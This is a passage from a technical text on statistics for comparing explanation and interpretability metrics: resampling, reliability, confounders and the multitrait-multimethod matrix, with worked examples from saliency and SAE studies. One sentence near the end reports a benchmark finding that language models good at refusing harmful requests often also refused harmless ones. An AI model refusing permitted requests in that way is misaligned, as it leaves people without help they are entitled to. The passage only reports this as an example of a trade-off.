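*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) describes several ways to draw the sample. Redrawing only the inputs shows whether the metrics would agree as well about the same methods on other inputs. Redrawing only the methods shows whether they would agree as well about other methods on the same inputs. Redrawing both shows how well they could be expected to agree in a new study with new methods and inputs. A team choosing among methods it already has can redraw only the inputs, but researchers claiming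 that one metric can generally replace another should redraw both.

The researchers tested these intervals on three summarization datasets. They split the systems and inputs into halves, computed a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times for each dataset.

| What the bootstrap redraws | How often the interval contained the new correlation |
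|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58%, 70% and 68% |
| Systems only | 76%, 81% and 80% |
| Both | 82%, 98% and 94% |

Redrawing only the inputs gave intervals that were much too narrow for predicting results on new systems. Redrawing both inputs and systems gave coverage closest to 95%, but the intervals were wide. On a dataset with 16 systems, the interval for the Kendall correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-2, a metric based on shared word pairs, ran from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore be putting anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

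A bootstrap over four methods is of little use. Only 24 of the 256 equally likely draws contain all four methods, and the rest contain duplicates. The usual alternative is Fisher's formula, which for Pearson's r gives a 95% interval of:

tanh(arctanh r ± 1.96/√(n − 3))

For the r of 0.96 in the example, the interval runs from −0.06 to 1.00. Even this interval may be too narrow, because the formula assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch and colleagues found that the scores in their datasets generally weren't. With so few methods, it is better to redraw only the inputs and state that the interval applies only to those methods. Neither approach corrects for noise in the metrics, which usually pulls correlations towards zero.

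A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the observed one. The researcher shuffles one metric's scores among the methods, recomputes the correlation and repeats. With four methods, a random shuffle has a 1 in 24 chance of producing perfect agreement.

Another version compares two metrics, X and Y, as substitutes for a third metric, Z, that takes more effort to measure. Deutsch and colleagues put X and Y on the same scale, randomly swap scores between them and recompute the difference between their correlations with Z. The p-value is the share of these differences that exceed the observed difference. To test the method's power, they compared a version of ROUGE with a degraded copy that scored only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the degradation more often than a bootstrap did. Williams' test, a standard choice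 in machine translation, almost never detected it.

### Testing many pairs of metrics

Ten metrics form 45 pairs. If none were related and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about two pairs would appear significant. Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.0011. Holm's correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both corrections keep the probability of any false positive at or below 5%.

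With few methods, even perfect agreement may not meet such thresholds. If two metrics rank six methods identically, the p-value is 1 in 720, or 0.0014, which is too high to pass when there are 45 pairs of metrics. Passing takes at least seven methods. Researchers can make the correction less strict by naming the few comparisons that matter in advance and labelling the rest exploratory, as Selbæk and Hammer did when they compared explanation methods.

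### Explanation size and other confounders

A confounder is a third property that affects both metrics. Length is one for rationales. A longer rationale usually has better comprehensiveness, because removing more features tends to lower the model's score further, and better sufficiency, because keeping more features tends to preserve the score. The two metrics can therefore correlate across rationales of mixed lengths even if they disagree about which is better in every pair of equal length. The simplest solution is to compare only rationales of the same length.

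If that isn't possible, a partial correlation can adjust for size. Let a be the rho between the two metrics, and let b and c be each metric's rho with size. The adjusted correlation is:

(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

If a is 0.6 and both b and c are 0.8, the result is −0.11, so size could account for the entire correlation. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship between ranks, so it may not remove the whole effect of size.

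Another approach is to compute the correlation within matched groups. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They compared the automated interpretability score with a steering score, which rates how well amplifying a latent moves the model's text towards the latent's concept without degrading the text. Across all 90 SAEs, tau-b was 0.30. Within groups of equal sparsity, it averaged 0.17 and ranged from 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs to −0.22 for a group with about ten times as many active latents.

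The matching was only partial, since each sparsity group still mixed three language models and five architectures. The paper also lists a "confidence interval" of about −0.37 to 0.37 for each group, whatever the group's correlation. This is the range chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated, not an interval around the measured correlation. For the sparsest group, the measured correlation of 0.54 falls outside it.

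Whether to control for a property depends on the claim being tested. The overall correlation is relevant to someone choosing among all 90 SAEs, because they are also choosing a sparsity level. To test whether interpretable latents are better for steering, other things being equal, a researcher needs the correlation within the matched groups.

### How the choice of items affects the result

If one metric ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, D, A, C, rho is 0. If the researcher adds a random attribution that both metrics rank last, rho rises to 0.5. Adding another explanation that both rank below the random one raises it to 0.71, although the metrics still don't agree about the original four methods.

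Deutsch and colleagues measured this effect in a 2022 study of summarization. BERTScore, a metric that compares the meanings of words, had a Kendall correlation with human ratings of 0.77 over all pairs of 16 systems, but only 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. For ROUGE-1, they looked at pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.5 points, the average improvement that papers reported for new systems. The correlation was 0.08 on one dataset and 0 on another, compared with 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs. These estimates are rough, because few pairs were that close and the human ratings may not have been precise enough to separate them.

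If two metrics correlate highly only because the comparison includes random explanations, both can separate very bad explanations from better ones, but they may not rank the same serious method first. Researchers who include random baselines should therefore report the correlation with and without them.

Removing items after seeing the results is riskier. Mathur and colleagues use a fixed rule. They compute the median distance of the human ratings from their own median, multiply it by 1.483 and exclude any system whose rating is more than 2.5 times this amount from the median. They ignore the automatic scores because a large disagreement with the human ratings may be evidence that the metric is bad. Even so, removing one Gujarati–English system raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82, so reporting only the second figure would have hidden a serious error. With two explanation metrics,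 no human ratings define the outliers, so researchers should decide which items to exclude before they compute any scores.

The measured agreement also depends on which property varies among the items. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) studied human ratings that combine a translation's adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) with its fluency. The systems in the standard test sets differed more in adequacy than in fluency, so the combined rating put 96% of pairs in the same order as adequacy alone, but only 76% in the same order as fluency alone. With artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the figures were 62% and 82%. The choice of systems therefore partly determined whether adequacy metrics or fluency metrics seemed to match human judgement better.

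An explanation metric that rewards both faithfulness and simplicity would correlate with simplicity metrics if the explanation methods being compared differed mainly in explanation length, and with faithfulness metrics if they differed mainly in faithfulness. A study of such a metric should therefore report how widely the methods vary on each criterion.

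## How noise and arbitrary settings lower the correlation

Many explanation metrics involve chance. Faithfulness correlation uses a random sample of feature subsets, and an automated interpretability score depends on which texts the language model happens to see. If two runs of such a metric on the same explanations give unrelated scores, the scores reflect only chance, and we should not expect them to match the scores of any other metric. A partly noisy metric can still correlate with others, but less than it would without the noise.

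### The attenuation formula

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, worked out how much noise weakens a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The true r is the correlation that metrics X and Y would have without noise. Reliability here means the share of the variance in a metric's scores that comes from stable differences between the items. The formula treats each score as a stable part plus a random error. Independent errors widen the spread of each metric's scores but don't change how much the two metrics vary together. The correlation falls because it is the shared variation divided by the spread.

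If the true correlation between two metrics is 0.9 and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.35. With these reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would appear as about 0.39, so that is the maximum to compare 0.35 with. Someone who compared it with 1 instead might conclude that the metrics measure different things.

Averaging several runs of each metric raises the highest correlation the two metrics can show. If one run has reliability R, the average of k runs has reliability kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]. Averaging five runs of each metric would raise the reliabilities from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.83 and 0.68, and the observed correlation from 0.35 to 0.68.

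### When the correction misleads

Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling estimates the true correlation, but only if the two metrics' errors are independent. When both metrics use the same random texts, a lucky sample can raise both scores. Suppose two metrics measure unrelated properties, each has a reliability of 0.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.3, and the correction doubles it to 0.6, although the true correlation is 0.

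The correction is also unstable when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. An observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.9 if the estimated reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. If they are 0.3 and 0.2 instead, it becomes 1.43, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

The reliabilities must also be computed from the same kind of score as the correlation. A metric may be unreliable for single images but very reliable for a method's average over 10,000 images. Using the single-image reliability to correct a correlation between averages would greatly overstate the correlation.

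A new baseline, for instance, can change what a metric measures, and the resulting differences in scores aren't noise. Correcting for them as if they were gives a correlation for a blend of the two versions, which may not describe either one. The corrected correlation also never describes the scores people actually have. Someone who picks explanations by a single noisy score gets the observed agreement, however high the true agreement is.

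### Intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability from repeated scores of the same items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

In this invented example, two metrics each score three SAE latents twice.

| Latent | Metric U, runs 1 and 2 | Metric V, runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7 | 8, 2 |
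| B | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| C | 3, 1 | 2, 8 |
| Average of each run | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| ICC | 0.8 | −1 |

With two runs, a common estimate of the ICC is (B − W) / (B + W), where W is the variance of a latent's two scores, averaged over all latents, and B is twice the variance of the latents' average scores. For metric U, B is 18 and W is 2, so the ICC is 0.8. It is below 1 only because every latent scores two points lower in run 2. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by such shifts and would be 1.

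Run 2 of metric V reverses the order of the latents, although the metric looks steadier because both runs have the same average. B is 0 and W is 12, so the ICC is −1. The ICC estimates a share of variance, which can't be negative. A negative estimate means scores of the same latent differ more than chance would predict from the overall spread, and in practice it indicates no reliability.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several raters:

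alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose a metric ranks three methods in the order A, B, C on one image and A, C, B on another. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The average squared difference over all possible pairs of the six ranks is 1.6, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58. An alpha of 1 means the metric ranks the methods identically on every image. Values near 0 indicate random rankings, and negative values indicate systematic disagreement.

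### Reliability of saliency metrics

In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues adapted these checks for saliency metrics from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. In their analogy, the neural network is the person taking the tests, the saliency methods are the tests, and the metric is the scoring scheme. The images are the raters, and each produces its own ranking of the methods.

They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the network. One metric altered the most important pixels first, and another altered the least important first. A third correlated each pixel's importance with the effect of altering that pixel alone. They replaced altered pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random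 colours.

| Type of reliability | Question | Statistic | Range of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does a metric rank the methods the same way on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Do different methods get their high scores on the same images? | Average Spearman's rho between methods | 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics give high scores to the same maps? | Spearman's rho between metrics | −0.22 to 0.77 |

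Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, so even the best result, 0.48, was poor. It came from replacing the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. Leaving out the edge detector, which ranked consistently low on the metric, reduced alpha to 0.37. Using random colours instead of the average colour, with the edge detector still included, reduced it from 0.48 to 0.22.

Some of the inconsistency behind a low alpha may be noise, and some may arise because different methods really are better on different images. Scoring the same maps again would help to separate the two. Tomsett and colleagues omitted this test on the grounds that their network and saliency methods always give the same output. But their metrics involved chance, since random colours vary from run to run and the single-pixel metric used only 100 of the 1,024 pixels, chosen at random.

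Noise mattered much less for comparing whole methods, because averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but the arbitrary settings still mattered. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient×input ranked best if the replacement was the average colour, while SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, ranked best if it was random colours. More images wouldn't settle this, because the choice of colour affects all of them.

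Across maps from the same method, the single-pixel metric had a rho of only 0 to 0.34 with the metric that altered the most important pixels first. That metric correlated better with a version of itself that used a different colour, at 0.57 to 0.77. Scores from altering the most important pixels first and the least important first had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. Lower scores are better when the least important pixels go first, and the researchers appear to have correlated the raw scores. If so, these positive correlations mean that maps that did well on one metric tended to do badly on the other. This may be because the network loses confidence on some images whichever pixels change.

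Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, repeated the inter-rater and inter-method tests on metrics for which the right answer is partly known. They built mosaics from four photographs, two of a target class and two of other classes, and assumed that importance for the target class should fall on its own photographs. Their precision metric is the share of positive importance that falls on those photographs. With ResNet50 and eight explanation methods, the metric's alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars, 0.71 on mosaics from 1,000 classes, and 0.25 on mosaics of two similar dog breeds. With VGG11, the figures were 0.56, 0.56 and 0.14. A metric's reliability therefore depends on the model and the data, and a value from one study may not apply to another.

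Across all the metrics, alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.98. The highest value was for sensitivity, the share of importance on the target photographs that is positive, on the dog mosaics. It is strange that a test of correctness would give its most consistent results there, because ResNet50 has trouble telling the breeds apart. A likely explanation is that some methods assign almost no negative importance anywhere, so they always do well on sensitivity. The ranking would then be consistent but weak evidence of which maps are correct.

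Fresz and colleagues' metrics also ranked the methods differently, even where each metric was fairly consistent from image to image. B-cos, a type of network that produces its own saliency maps, scored high on precision but close to 0 on specificity, the share of the importance assigned to the other photographs that is negative. Noise can't explain this conflict, so repeating the measurements wouldn't remove it.

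### Automated interpretability scores

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* contains a much more detailed test of reliability, for metrics that score descriptions of SAE latents. One language model writes a description after seeing texts that activate the latent, and a language model then uses the description in one of four ways:

| Score | Task for the language model | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent activates, from 0 to 10 | Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activation |
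| Detection | Decide which texts activate the latent | Average of the shares of activating and non-activating texts that it classifies correctly |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words or word parts in a text fit the description | The same average, for correctly and incorrectly marked examples |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each text expresses the described concept | How consistently the texts that express the concept activate the latent more than those that don't |

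Guessing scores 0 on simulation and 0.5 on detection and fuzzing. Simulation normally involves a prediction for each token (a word or part of a word), and the researchers describe it that way, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per text.

The researchers tested SAEs trained on two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with up to about 260 latents in each experiment. They varied four choices one at a time:

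- **Corpus:** they took texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), from C4 (web pages), from Wikipedia or from computer code on GitHub.
- **Draw:** they picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the latent most, and did this five times.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- **Paraphrase:** they scored the original description and three rewordings.

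Gemini Flash did all the scoring, so the results don't measure the effect of changing the scoring model. The table gives the ICC for each choice, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good.

| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
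| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Changing the texts affected every score substantially, while rewording the description had little effect except on fuzzing. For one latent in Pythia-160M, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The instability must have come mostly from the texts used for scoring, and comparing the descriptions wouldn't have revealed it.

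The researchers also estimated how much of the variation each choice caused. Draws accounted for about half of it for simulation and over 60% for purity in both models. For detection, the corpus had the largest share, at 60% for Pythia-160M and 46% for Apertus-8B. For fuzzing, the largest share came from the corpus in Pythia-160M (48%) and the paraphrase in Apertus-8B (57%). The SAE's architecture, which many papers use these scores to compare, accounted for 15% of the variation in detection for Apertus-8B and at most 3% in the other seven pairs of metric and model. These figures exclude the stable differences between latents, and they are approximate because the researchers didn't test every combination of choices.

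Some of this variation reflects real differences between datasets. A latent that responds to legal language may deserve a different score on Wikipedia than on computer code. But the scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections, so specialised latents can't explain all of it.

The average simulation score across latents varied widely between the five draws, although draws should matter least because nobody has a reason to prefer one random sample to another. The averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in Apertus-8B. Two different models are unlikely to follow the same pattern by chance, so something common to all the latents in a draw probably shifted the scores. Such a shift lowers the version of the ICC that the researchers used for draws, but it wouldn't change the order of the latents.

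However, the order was also unstable. For simulation, the ten highest-scoring latents from different draws overlapped no more than chance would predict in either model. After paraphrasing, the overlap was 28 times the chance level in Pythia-160M and 44 times in Apertus-8B. A researcher who uses simulation scores from one draw to pick ten latents for closer study would therefore probably pick different ones with another draw.

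A low ICC can also mean that the latents barely differ on the metric. Average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly above guessing, which leaves little stable difference between latents to measure. Detection scores are coarse because each latent is tested on only ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across latents in the experiment on draws was about the same size, at 0.05 to 0.06. More texts per latent would probably make detection more reliable.

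Detection and fuzzing had ICCs of 0.18 and 0.35 across draws for Pythia-160M. By the attenuation formula, their correlation across latents would be only about 0.25 even if they measured exactly the same property, assuming independent errors. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Apertus-8B. Averaging five draws would raise the maximum for Pythia-160M to about 0.62. The formula gives no usable maximum for simulation and purity because the ICCs are negative.

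These limits apply to single latents. An average over hundreds of latents is less noisy, but averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects a whole draw or the variation from retraining an SAE with a different random seed.

### Soft scoring, hard scoring and the form of the annotation

Some settings change rankings even without randomness. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) studied metrics that compare a saliency map with an annotation of the relevant part of an image. Soft scoring uses the map's importance values directly. Hard scoring first turns the map into a yes-or-no mask, which kept the top 10% of values in the main comparison. The annotation can be a filled region, its boundary, a box around it or a single point.

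The study covered four attribution methods and four datasets: two-dimensional artificial shapes, three-dimensional artificial shapes, brain MRI scans and chest CT scans. For each method, the researchers ranked the four forms of annotation by the method's scores, once with soft and once with hard scoring. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans.

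These values don't show whether the two kinds of scoring rank the methods alike, but the scores in the paper's appendix do. Switching from soft to hard scoring changed the best method in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and annotation form:

| Dataset | Tau for annotation forms | Annotation forms for which the best method changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional shapes | 0.67 | 1 of 4 |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 4 of 4 |
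| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.42 | 3 of 4 |
| Chest scans | −0.17 | 1 of 4 |

On the brain scans, soft scoring ranked Guided Grad-CAM first and hard scoring ranked Grad-CAM first, whatever the form of annotation. On the chest scans, where tau was lowest, the Saliency method stayed first for three of the four forms. Tau would therefore mislead a reader about which dataset had more disagreement over the best method.

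Changing only the form of annotation also changed which method scored best, in two of the four datasets with soft scoring and in three with hard scoring. On the two-dimensional shapes, for example, Integrated Gradients scored best under soft scoring when the annotations were regions, boxes or points, but Guided Grad-CAM scored best when they were boundaries.

When Karagoz and colleagues resampled the images 1,000 times, the main patterns in their results persisted, so a larger sample probably wouldn't make the two kinds of scoring agree. Hard scoring adds another arbitrary setting, the share of pixels to keep. Changing that share had the most effect on a metric based on the distance between the map and the annotation, and hardly affected one that checks only whether the most important pixel lies inside the annotation.

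### What to measure first

Before interpreting a correlation, researchers should rerun both metrics on the same items, changing only what is random. They should calculate reliability for the same kind of score that goes into the correlation, whether for one latent or a method's average. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends starting with new random draws, because they take the fewest resources and often reveal the most instability. It treats an ICC below 0.5, or an overlap between top-ranked latents of less than twice the chance level, as a warning. The reliability of human ratings also needs measuring, because raters disagree.

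The reliabilities of the two metrics limit how high the observed correlation can be. If the ceiling is 0.4, a correlation of 0.35 is close to the maximum. If the ceiling is 0.9, the same correlation indicates that the metrics themselves differ. When the ceiling is low, averaging more runs is better than relying on the correction.

The same reruns can show whether two metrics share noise. The researcher correlates metric X with metric Y within one run, then correlates X from that run with Y from another run that used different random texts. If the correlation is clearly higher within a run, part of that within-run correlation comes from computing both metrics on the same texts.

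The researcher should change one setting at a time, such as the replacement colour, the corpus or the choice between soft and hard scoring, and report the correlation for each version. An average over settings could hide a reversal. If two metrics have a correlation of 0.6 with one replacement colour and −0.2 with another, the average is 0.2, even though the correlation is negative with the second colour.

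## What a high, low or negative correlation shows

Rerunning two metrics shows how high their correlation could be, but doesn't explain its actual value. Two reliable metrics with a correlation of 0.7 may measure the same criterion, but they may also share a flaw or both reward long explanations. A correlation near zero is just as ambiguous. The table lists the main possible causes and a check for each.

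| Correlation | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both metrics measure the same criterion | See whether they still agree when they use very different procedures |
| High | They share a procedure | See whether the procedure also gives matching scores for different criteria |
| High | A third property, such as length, affects both | Compare only explanations of equal length |
| High | The items are very mixed | Recompute within each dataset and without random baselines |
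| High | The test data give away the answers | Shuffle the explanations among the items and see whether the metrics still agree |
| Low | They measure different criteria | See whether each agrees with other metrics for its own criterion |
| Low | They specify one criterion differently | Give both the same settings, such as the same baseline |
| Low | Noise | Rerun both metrics on the same items |
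| Low | The items are too similar | Compare the spread between items with the spread between reruns, and add more varied items |
| Low or negative | One metric is faulty | Score random explanations and explanations whose true order is known |
| Negative | Higher is better on only one of the metrics | Score an obviously good and an obviously bad explanation |
| Negative | The criteria conflict | See whether other metrics for the same criteria show the same conflict |
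| Negative | A third property raises one score and lowers the other | Compare only explanations that match on that property |

These causes can hide one another. For example, noise can lower a correlation that explanation length has inflated, leaving a moderate value that looks trustworthy.

A narrow range of scores can lower the correlation between two metrics even when neither is faulty, which makes the problem easy to overlook. Suppose two metrics have a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.8. If a study includes only explanations whose scores on one metric have a third of the usual spread, the correlation drops to about 0.41. This can happen when researchers compare only the leading methods, or only the SAE latents that did best on an earlier test.

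A negative correlation can reflect a real conflict between two criteria. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on standard tests and found that models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones. Researchers had introduced the tests with harmless requests because a model can also fail by being too cautious. Explanations can involve a similar trade-off, since adding features may make an explanation more faithful but less simple.

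But a faulty metric can produce a negative correlation too. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) scored six explanation methods and a random baseline on a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. One metric, insertion rank correlation, puts the words back from least to most important and tests whether the model's score rises steadily. The random baseline came first on this metric, at 0.60, and LIME came last, at 0.34, although LIME did very well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

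Across the seven sets of explanations, Spearman's rho between the published scores for insertion rank correlation and for the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency is −0.71. Without the random baseline, it is still −0.54, and someone could easily mistake this for a trade-off. Zhou and Shah concluded that the insertion metric is fundamentally flawed. A likely reason is that a random order spreads the influential words evenly, so the score climbs gradually, whereas a good ranking puts them all at the end.

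### Convergent and discriminant validity

A metric has convergent validity if it agrees with other metrics for the same criterion, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with metrics for other criteria. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) that a new test needs both, so a high correlation with a test of something else can count against it. Their classic case was a 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three of the test's subtests correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with three subtests of mental alertness. The scores therefore gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

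Campbell and Fiske also argued that every score reflects both what a test is meant to measure and how the test measures it. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices, probably because the raters' general impression of a teacher influenced both. A language model that judges explanations might similarly give a fluent explanation high marks for faithfulness as well as readability.

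The multitrait-multimethod matrix separates the two influences. Researchers measure at least two criteria, each with the same two or more procedures, and correlate every pair of scores. Campbell and Fiske look for four patterns:

1. Metrics for the same criterion correlate well above zero even though they use different procedures.
2. They correlate more than metrics that share neither a criterion nor a procedure.
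3. They correlate more than metrics for different criteria that share a procedure.
4. The criteria relate to one another in the same way whichever procedures measure them.

The last pattern needs at least three criteria, because two criteria have only one relationship between them. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed even the second requirement, and thought failing the third was probably typical.

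In this invented example, researchers score SAE latents for faithfulness and readability. The perturbation metric for faithfulness switches the latent off and measures how much the model's output changes. The perturbation metric for readability removes words to find those that activate the latent, then measures how similar those words are in meaning. A language-model judge also rates each latent on both criteria. The values in brackets are reliabilities.

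These results support the metrics:

| | Faithfulness, perturbation | Readability, perturbation | Faithfulness, judge | Readability, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, perturbation | (0.90) | | | |
| Readability, perturbation | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.65 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Readability, judge | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.80) |

The two faithfulness metrics correlate at 0.65 and the two readability metrics at 0.60, although the metrics within each pair use different procedures. No other pair correlates above 0.35.

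These results expose a procedure effect:

| | Faithfulness, perturbation | Readability, perturbation | Faithfulness, judge | Readability, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, perturbation | (0.90) | | | |
| Readability, perturbation | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Faithfulness, judge | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Readability, judge | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | (0.80) |

The judge's two ratings now have a correlation of 0.75, close to the maximum of 0.82 that their reliabilities allow. Both ratings appear to reflect the same general opinion. A researcher who used only the judge would conclude that readable latents are usually faithful, but the correlation is at most 0.15 when different procedures measure the two criteria.

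In the first matrix, metrics that share neither criterion nor procedure still correlate at 0.20. This may be because readable latents are slightly more faithful, or because the two procedures have something in common, such as the texts they use. A common influence would raise every correlation between the procedures, including the 0.65. Campbell and Fiske therefore put more weight on the gap between 0.65 and 0.20 than on either value alone. A common influence could also cancel out a negative relationship between the criteria, leaving a correlation of zero.

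*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of the original approach: its correlations include measurement error, it has no formal significance tests, and it can be unclear what counts as a procedure. Marsh, Guo and colleagues address the first two by measuring each combination in several ways, estimating the correlations without the error, and testing whether the average correlations differ between kinds of pair. They demonstrated this on data from 18,047 people, a much larger sample than the number of items in most comparisons of explanation methods.

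Better statistics can't settle what counts as a procedure. Removing features one at a time and removing them all together could be two procedures for measuring faithfulness or, as Shanklin and colleagues would argue, two specifications of it. If they are two specifications, what looks like an effect of procedure is a real difference in what the metrics measure. Marsh and colleagues recommend treating both dimensions of the matrix as potentially meaningful.

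It also helps to predict the pattern of correlations before computing it, because it is easy to find a plausible interpretation of almost any pattern afterwards. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers testing a language model for an ability such as reasoning should begin by stating how that ability relates to others. Someone testing a faithfulness metric could likewise predict that it will correlate with how well people can forecast the model's behaviour, but not with how fluently the explanation is worded.

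### A matrix for concept-based explanations

In 2024, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* applied Campbell and Fiske's approach to 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from the small language model Pythia-70M.

The faithfulness measures change the model's activations, either by nudging them towards the concept that the neuron or latent represents or by removing that concept entirely. They then record the change in the model's prediction error, its output probabilities as a whole, its score for the token it predicted, or its score for the correct token. The researchers left out one of these eight combinations because it was too slow.

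Most of the readability measures test whether words related to a concept have similar meanings. "Input" measures use words that activate the concept, and "output" measures use words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce. Two formulas, UCI and UMass, count how often words occur together. Two others compare the words' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), one by distance and the other by the angle between them (cosine similarity). The last measure is a simulation score from a language model.

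The researchers required a reliability of at least 0.9, both when they repeated a measurement and when they compared different batches of text. Ten of the 14 measures passed:

| Type of measure | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, removing the concept | All four | None |
| Faithfulness, nudging towards the concept | Predicted token, correct token | Prediction error |
| Readability, input words | Embedding distance, cosine similarity | UCI, UMass |
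| Readability, output words | Embedding distance, cosine similarity | None |
| Readability, language model | None | Simulation score |

Three people then rated the readability of each concept's input and output words from 1 to 5, without knowing whether it came from a neuron or an SAE. Kendall's tau between pairs of raters was 0.72 to 0.81. The next table gives Spearman's rho between the ratings and the automatic measures:

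| Measure | Ratings of input words | Ratings of output words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Input, embedding distance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Input, cosine similarity | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Output, embedding distance | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Output, cosine similarity | 0.23 | 0.80 |

These figures support the paper's recommendation of cosine similarity as a cheap substitute for human ratings. But the paper also says its experiments showed that all the measures that passed the reliability test are valid, and the result of 0.26 for input embedding distance doesn't support that. The simulation score failed the reliability test, yet it matched the ratings of input words almost as well as the best measure did. Averaging several runs might have made it reliable enough, although one run already cost about a dollar per concept.

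In the matrix, the faithfulness measures had an average tau of about 0.5 with one another, so two of them typically put three-quarters of pairs in the same order. Their correlations with the readability measures were only 0.0 to 0.3. The researchers took these results as evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

That conclusion is plausible, but the design doesn't fully test it. Every faithfulness measure in the matrix records how much the model's output changes when its activations change, whereas every readability measure compares the meanings of words. The gap between 0.5 and 0.3 could therefore come partly from measures of the same criterion using similar procedures. The faithfulness measures agreed more when they used the same kind of change or recorded the same effect. Mixing neurons and latents may also have raised the correlations, because the latents scored better on average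 on both criteria. This effect was probably small, since it would also have raised the correlations between faithfulness and readability, some of which were near zero.

### When the design is not fully crossed

Existing metrics rarely come in a neat grid with every procedure applied to every criterion. Desai and colleagues had the same problem with 56 AI benchmarks, on which they tested 53 models. Researchers could adapt their solution to explanation metrics:

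1. **Label every test.** They gave each benchmark a concept, such as reasoning or bias, and a format, such as multiple choice or free answers that a language model judges.
2. **Remove uninformative tests.** They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median model, and four whose rankings depended on output formatting.
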